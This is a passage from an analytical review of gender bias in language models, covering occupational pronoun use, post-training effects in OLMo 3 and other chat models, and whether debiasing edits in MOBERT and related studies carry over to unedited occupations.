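The cutoff makes sense for their purpose, since a gender share based on a handful of mentions wouldn't mean much. But it removes the rare occupations, where a frequency effect should be easiest to see. "Nurse" and "doctor" both passed it, so neither was rare in the SFT data, and both must be very common in the pretraining text. Wei and colleagues' BERT models learned verb forms from far fewer than 500 examples. A shortage of examples is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between nurses and doctors in OLMo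 3, and the gender share of each word is a much better one.

This is relevant to MOBERT because it shows that a large gap between two medical occupations can exist when both words are common. It doesn't show that the 64 edits were enough, because OLMo 3 could call nurses "she" without unlearning anything about them.

The excluded titles would make a good test of frequency in post-training. A researcher could pair occupations that had the same female share in the base model but differ in how often the SFT data mentions them, with thousands of mentions for one and a few dozen for the other. The researcher would then compare how far SFT moved each occupation. If the common one moved much further, OLMo 3 had learned something about that job, whereas equal shifts would mean it had mostly learned to write about women whatever the job. All the versions of OLMo 3 are public, so the test would require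 new narratives but no new training.

### Equal numbers don't mean equal stories

Post-training did more than make more characters female. In the other half of the experiment, Gadhia and colleagues stated the character's gender and measured how much the narratives' content varied. They turned each narrative into a vector and calculated the average distance between vectors for the same kind of character.

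In the base model, narratives about women varied slightly more than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training increased the variation for men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. For women, the increase was 0.27 after SFT and not clearly different from zero after the later stages. In the chat versions, narratives about men therefore varied more than those about women.

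When the prompt left the gender open, this difference between men and women largely disappeared. Explicitly asking for a woman seems to have narrowed the range of stories the model wrote about women, an effect that can't be detected by counting pronouns.

### Other chat models

Other models also show the combination of more women and the same ranking of jobs. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten chat models write the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and several versions of Gemini and Gemma. The researchers inferred each character's gender from the name, and these inferences matched human labels 98.8% of the time.

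Most models made between 65% and just over 80% of their characters female. Across all ten, at least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only 5. Every model had a lower share of men than the US workforce, by 14 to 29 percentage points on average.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most female to most male and compared this ranking with one from US labour statistics and another from a 2003 survey of people's views on how male or female each job was. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of jobs and 0 if they agree on half. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to the survey (0.46 to 0.74) than to the labour statistics (0.34 to 0.66).

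They take this to mean that the models reflect stereotypes more than real employment. The evidence points that way, but for some models the difference is tiny. GPT-4o scored 0.57 on the survey and 0.54 on the labour statistics, so it ordered about 78% and 77% of the pairs correctly. The labour statistics also group some jobs, such as writers and authors, into one category and so can't rank them against each other, while the survey rated them separately. That alone could slightly lower the agreement with the labour statistics.

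Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the female majority. They cite GPT-2 XL, which had no post-training and made 82% of its characters male. The comparison is weak because GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller than GPT-4o, and OpenAI trained it on different text. The OLMo experiments, which compare versions of the same model, support part of the claim. But OLMo 3's base model also leaned female, so GPT-2 XL's results don't reliably show how a recent model behaves before post-training.

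Recent chat models don't all favour women. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, analysed 723,392 stories from various models in several languages. GPT-5.4 made 60% of its main characters women, while GPT-5 Mini, from the same developer, made 60% of them men. These figures cover all kinds of characters, not just people described by their jobs, so they can't be compared with the results for nurses or doctors.

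If post-training mainly shifts the overall lean, pronouns should vary most between models for occupations in the middle of the ranking and hardly change for those at the ends. The earlier stories about health workers fit this, because the four chat models differed much more on doctors than on nurses.

### What happened to "they"

None of these experiments measured how often models used neutral pronouns. Thaler and colleagues discarded responses without gendered words, Gadhia and colleagues left narratives with no stated gender out of their regression, and Chen and colleagues relied on names and excluded the few that were neutral.

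Discarding neutral pronouns can make a model look more gendered than it is. Suppose a chat model describes a nurse 100 times and uses "they" in 70 responses, "she" in 24 and "he" in 6. After the 70 are discarded, the female share is 80%. A model that used "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times would also score 80%, despite never using "they". Post-training could have substantially raised OLMo 7B's neutral pronoun rate, and the results would not show it.

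The prompts also affected how easily a model could use "they". A request for a story with a full name, or for a narrative with the gender filled in, practically asks for a man or a woman. Once the model has called the nurse Maria, "she" is the natural pronoun for the rest of the story, and Kotek and colleagues found that models use the pronoun that matches such a name nearly every time. MOBERT's test sentences had no names in the gap and no story around them, so a chat model that makes 98% of its fictional nurses women might still prefer "their" in a sentence about what a nurse should do at the end of a shift.

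## Do edits carry over to occupations that were not edited?

Schaefer and Roberts tested MOBERT only on occupations whose pronouns they had edited. Testing it on other occupations would show whether it had learned to use "they" for particular job titles or for workers in general. If it also used "they" for unedited occupations, an occupation's own edit count couldn't be the whole cause of its neutral pronoun rate. The frequency explanation would gain support if the model kept using "he" and "she" for those occupations.

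Carry-over also matters for the five occupations in the test, because the 298 edits for physicians might have raised the rate for nurses. The toy model can give a rough idea of how large this effect could be if we assume that each edit also counts as a fraction of an edit for the other four occupations, and that the prior association has a weight of 50 examples for all five.

| Value of an edit to another occupation | Effective edits, physician | Effective edits, nurse | Neutral probability, physician | Neutral probability, nurse |
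|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 64 | 86% | 58% |
| One tenth of an edit | 334 | 123 | 87% | 72% |
| Half an edit | 476 | 359 | 91% | 88% |

Without carry-over, the counts produce a gap of 28 points. If an edit to another occupation has half the effect of a direct edit, the gap is only 3 points. Strong carry-over would therefore help explain why MOBERT's overall rate rose so much, but the low rate for nurses would need a different explanation, such as a stronger prior association.

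### Translating professions left out of the training

The clearest evidence of carry-over comes from translation. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) trained systems to translate English into German, Spanish and Hebrew, then fine-tuned them on 388 sentences such as "The engineer finished her work", one masculine and one feminine for each of 194 professions. They tested the systems on WinoMT, which Iluz and colleagues also used.

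Many of the 194 professions also appear in WinoMT, so a system could have improved just by learning the feminine forms of those words. To check this, Saunders and Byrne made a second set that left out every profession in WinoMT. This left 216 sentences, and they brought the total back to 388 by adding sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work".

| Language | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After, without the tested professions | After, with all 194 professions | Share of the gain achieved without them |
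|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 60.1% | 71.2% | 78.3% | 61% |
| Spanish | 49.6% | 64.1% | 68.6% | 76% |
| Hebrew | 51.3% | 56.5% | 65.7% | 36% |

The systems improved in all three languages on professions that were absent from the fine-tuning. Their original training data had included those professions, so the words weren't new to them. The Hebrew system had trained on only 185,000 sentence pairs, compared with 17.5 million for German, and may have learned too few feminine forms to use them without direct examples.

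Part of the carry-over was probably a general push towards feminine forms. Before fine-tuning, the German system produced 3.4 masculine forms for every feminine one, although the test is balanced. Fine-tuning without the tested professions reduced this to 1.7. If the system already responded to "she", but too weakly to overcome its masculine default, this push would correct many of its errors. A similar push towards "they" in MOBERT would raise the neutral pronoun rate for every occupation.

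Including the tested professions added another 4.5 to 9.2 points, which suggests some word-by-word learning too. But some of that gain may come from having more sentences about professions (388 instead of 216), regardless of which professions they covered.

The full set is also a rare case in which every occupation had the same number of examples. The stereotype gap shrank from 13.4 to 6.5 points in German but only from 26.4 to 20.2 in Hebrew. Longer training raised the accuracy in Hebrew to 72.6% and left the gap at 21.0. Equal counts in the fine-tuning data were evidently not enough to make the professions behave alike. (The Spanish gap is hard to interpret because the original system made nearly everyone male, which kept the gap close to zero.)

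More examples didn't guarantee a larger effect either. Saunders and Byrne also fine-tuned the German system on 2.1 million ordinary sentences with gendered words, plus a gender-swapped copy of each. Accuracy reached only 64.0%, far below the result for the 388 handwritten sentences. But they had used the original system to translate the swapped sentences, so many of the translations probably contained the errors that the fine-tuning was meant to remove.

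These figures are all averages over many professions, so carry-over happened on average but may not have reached every profession. An 11-point increase in German could combine large improvements for some professions with none for others.

### Language models and unseen professions

In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) modified LLaMA 7B, a left-to-right model from Meta, using prompts about one set of professions, then measured its bias in pronoun prediction on another set. For each prompt, they subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he". They then calculated a coefficient for how strongly this difference followed people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female the profession was. A coefficient of zero means that the stereotype had no linear effect on the prediction.

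The paper that introduced DAMA compares it with MEMIT and LoRA. MEMIT rewrites specific associations inside a model, and LoRA trains a small number of added parameters. In nine upper layers, DAMA removes the directions that best connect stereotyped prompts to gendered pronouns.

| Version of LLaMA 7B | Effect of stereotype | Effect of a word's actual gender | WinoBias stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
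| Original | 0.235 | 0.320 | 40.3 points |
| MEMIT | 0.209 | 0.282 | 40.5 points |
| LoRA | 0.144 | 0.261 | 34.4 points |
| DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 | 31.5 points |

MEMIT reduced the effect of the stereotype by 11% on professions that were not edited, LoRA by 39% and DAMA by almost all of it. Limisiewicz and colleagues think MEMIT did so little because it changes information about the specific professions it edits. That makes sense, but to confirm it we would need to know MEMIT's effect on the professions it did edit. If that effect was also small, the method didn't work very well even on those professions.

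DAMA also removed most of the model's reliance on gender that is part of a word's meaning, as in "actress" (third column), so the model had partly stopped using the noun to choose between "he" and "she". Although the stereotype no longer affected pronoun prediction, a large gap remained in pronoun resolution. DAMA was less effective in the larger LLaMA models. In the 65-billion-parameter model, the stereotype coefficient fell only from 0.249 to 0.185.

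MOBERT's training was closer to LoRA than to the other two methods, because both adjust a model gradually using examples. The LoRA result suggests that MOBERT's edits could have partly carried over to unedited occupations. But LoRA also made LLaMA much worse at predicting text in general, which may explain some of the reduction.

A more recent experiment found almost complete carry-over on a different task. Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to describe workers using at least one word like "confident" and at least one like "caring". The training data had 50 sentences for each of 15 occupations, and the test covered those occupations and five others. Only about 20 of 15,000 test sentences failed to include both kinds of word.

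Mahesh doesn't give separate results for the five held-out occupations, but their failure rate can't be much higher than the average. If each occupation had an equal share of the test sentences, the five had 3,750 between them. Even if all 20 failures came from those five, their failure rate would be about 0.5%. Fifty examples per occupation is also close to the 64 edits for nurses, and both models were trained for three passes through the data.

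But generalising from this task was much easier than generalising from a pronoun change. The training sentences came from 18 templates, so the model could learn a sentence pattern and insert any job title. It didn't have to overcome a strong association between a title and a pronoun.

*LFTF* (Qin, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also seems unable to test carry-over, because its training and test sets apparently share professions. The study combined 262 professions with nine sentence openings and divided the resulting 2,358 prompts into training, development and test sets. A random split of that size would leave about 99% of the professions with at least one prompt in the training set. A low bias score on the test prompts would then show that the model could handle new openings, but not whether it could handle new professions.

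### Ten passages or a hundred

If the pronouns a model uses for an occupation depended mainly on how many edits involved that occupation, editing a handful of passages should have little effect on most occupations. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, fine-tuned BERT-Base on 10, 50 or 100 edited passages. They chose the passages in which BERT most strongly preferred one gendered word to its counterpart, regardless of occupation. In one version, they replaced gendered words with neutral ones, such as "he" with "they", and in another they used phrases such as "he or she".

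The table shows their results for passages from Wikipedia. Both tests measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped option, and 50 is ideal.

| Training | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT-Base | 60.3 | 57.3 |
| Neutral words, 10 passages | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Neutral words, 100 passages | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| "He or she", 10 passages | 59.4 | 54.6 |
| "He or she", 100 passages | 58.0 | 54.5 |

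The neutral words, which are the closest match to the edits for MOBERT, had no useful effect on StereoSet. The "he or she" version did better, but the improvements were small. In a related set of runs with this version, the standard deviation on CrowS-Pairs was between 1.3 and 3.1 points, about as large as most of the changes in the table.

Thakur and colleagues treat the similar results for 10 and 100 passages as a sign that their method needs very few examples. The similarity could equally mean that neither set of passages had much effect. "Ten examples" also understates the size of the intervention, because the ten Wikipedia passages contained an average of 191 gendered words.

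This experiment provides little evidence about whether edits carry over. It doesn't compare occupations that appeared in the passages with those that didn't, and both tests cover many stereotypes unrelated to work. A score closer to 50 also doesn't necessarily mean more neutral predictions. In one printed example, BERT predicted "she" for someone "very caring and kind" before the fine-tuning and "he" afterward.

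### What remained after swapping

Counterfactual data augmentation is a better test of what happens when every occupation has a balanced gender share. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) named the method and tried it on two pronoun-resolution systems and a small language model. They measured how differently each one treated "he" and "she" with 64 occupations.

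The average difference fell from 3.00 to 1.03 in one resolution system and from 2.95 to 0.93 in the other, so about a third remained. One reason is that both systems started from word vectors that other researchers had trained on unbalanced text. When Lu and colleagues also removed gender associations from the vectors in the first system, the difference fell further, to 0.51.

The gendered words left unswapped may also have mattered. Lu and colleagues didn't swap gendered words that referred to named people, to avoid sentences about a male Queen Elizabeth. With exceptions like this to keep the text grammatical and sensible, the language model's bias fell from 0.054 to 0.029. When they swapped every gendered word, it fell to 0.008. The swaps in the MOBERT abstracts had similar exceptions.

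Lu and colleagues chart results for individual occupations. Nurses, therapists and flight attendants had a strong female association in the first resolution system, and swapping reduced it. But they don't compare these changes with how often each occupation appeared in the training text. And since they swapped the whole text, no occupation in it could serve as an unedited control.

The measured bias also depends on how the differences are averaged. In the second resolution system, the bias after swapping was 0.93 if every difference counted as positive, but only 0.07 if male and female leanings could cancel out. The second figure would be misleading on its own, because the typical occupation still leaned clearly toward one gender.

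*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* describes a more recent attempt, in which researchers continued BERT-Base's training on news sentences and their swapped copies. The model's bias score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. The score averages base-2 logarithms, so the more likely pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as likely as the other before this training and 1.06 times as likely afterwards. Male and female leanings can't cancel out in this score.

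The researchers selected training sentences that mentioned any of 60 occupations and then tested the model on the same 60, so the result doesn't directly show whether the training would have changed other occupations. The main score is also an average, so it can be close to zero even when one occupation is far from balanced. If 59 occupations were perfectly balanced and the last favoured one pronoun by a factor of 28, the average would be 0.08.

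Few occupations could have stayed unchanged, though, because no more than about four could have kept a bias equal to the original average. The training set had roughly 3,200 original sentences, an average of about 54 per occupation, and news reports presumably mention judges far more often than hygienists. If many of the rarer occupations had only a few sentences, they must have changed either because of carry-over or because the model was trained on those few sentences 200 times. Sentence counts for each occupation would help separate these explanations.

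The researchers plotted ten occupations individually. In BERT-Base, most of them ended up close to an even gender split. In DistilBERT, a smaller model, "nurse", "secretary" and "engineer" were among those that still leaned towards one gender.

### When "nurse" changes less than the average

In an earlier experiment, described in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-Base further on several gigabytes of Wikipedia sentences about professions, along with gender-swapped copies. They measured bias as the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". There was a much larger exception in this experiment, which was not visible in the average.

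| BERT-Base | Average size of bias, 303 professions | "Nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.44 | −0.7 |
| All parameters trained | 0.16 | −0.5 |
| Only new profession vectors trained | 0.13 | 0.1 |

When Fatemi and colleagues trained all the parameters, the average bias fell by 64%, but the bias for "nurse" fell by only about 29%. A strong prior association probably explains the smaller drop better than a shortage of examples does, because Wikipedia mentions nurses often and each sentence had a swapped copy.

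The other version of the experiment supports this explanation. Fatemi and colleagues gave each profession a new vector with random values and trained only those vectors in BERT. This removed whatever the old vector for "nurse" had contributed to the preference for "she". The bias for "nurse" almost disappeared and even reversed slightly.

Training changed only the parameters belonging to individual professions, so examples of "physician" couldn't alter the prediction for "nurse". Carry-over therefore isn't necessary for reducing bias when each profession has plenty of examples. It may matter more when an occupation has only a few dozen, as in the MOBERT abstracts.

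Nurse is one of 303 professions, and Fatemi and colleagues may have chosen it as an example because the contrast was large. A side-by-side comparison of nurses and physicians would be more useful here. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) compares "nurse" with "doctor" in ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. A different debiasing method narrowed the gap between "he" and "she" for both words, but the comparison uses only one sentence, about a worker in a famous hospital.

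### How much of the learning is shared?

The evidence suggests that models learn both general patterns and facts about individual occupations, and that the general part can be large. The best support is the translation experiment, where more than half of the improvement in German and Spanish appeared without any examples of the tested professions. The LoRA results also support this.

There is good reason to expect carry-over in MOBERT too, because its edits introduced the same few words, "they", "them" and "their", for every occupation. A German translator has to produce a different feminine noun for each profession, though many of these end in "-in". On the other hand, MOBERT also trained on many abstracts in which patients and named people kept "he" or "she", so it had to learn when to use a neutral pronoun, and the job title was one of the best available clues.

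Shared learning could even produce the gap between physicians and nurses if their edit counts had no effect. Suppose that, without the edits, the probability of a neutral pronoun would be 12% for physicians and 0.7% for nurses, or log-odds of about −2 and −5. If the edits as a whole add 4 to both log-odds, the probabilities become 88% and 27%, so "they" becomes the likely choice only for physicians. These starting probabilities are invented, but they are compatible with 1965BERT's low overall rate.

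The same argument can't rule out the frequency explanation. If physicians and nurses started at the same point, a larger push for physicians would produce a similar gap. The other experiments don't show which explanation is right for MOBERT, because none of them combines neutral pronouns, held-out occupations and separate results for each occupation.

Schaefer and Roberts could partly answer this question with their existing models. They could give 1965BERT and MOBERT the same sentences about occupations that were not edited, such as opticians if none appeared in the 1,400 abstracts, and compare the log-odds of a neutral pronoun. A large increase would show that the edits carried over.

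One more training run would show how much the edited nurse examples contributed to the 30% neutral pronoun rate for nurses. The researchers could delete those 64 or so examples instead of editing them, keep all the other edits and train the model again. If the rate fell to nearly zero, the nurse edits were responsible for most of it. If it stayed near 30%, they had contributed little, and having too few of them would be a poor explanation for the gap.
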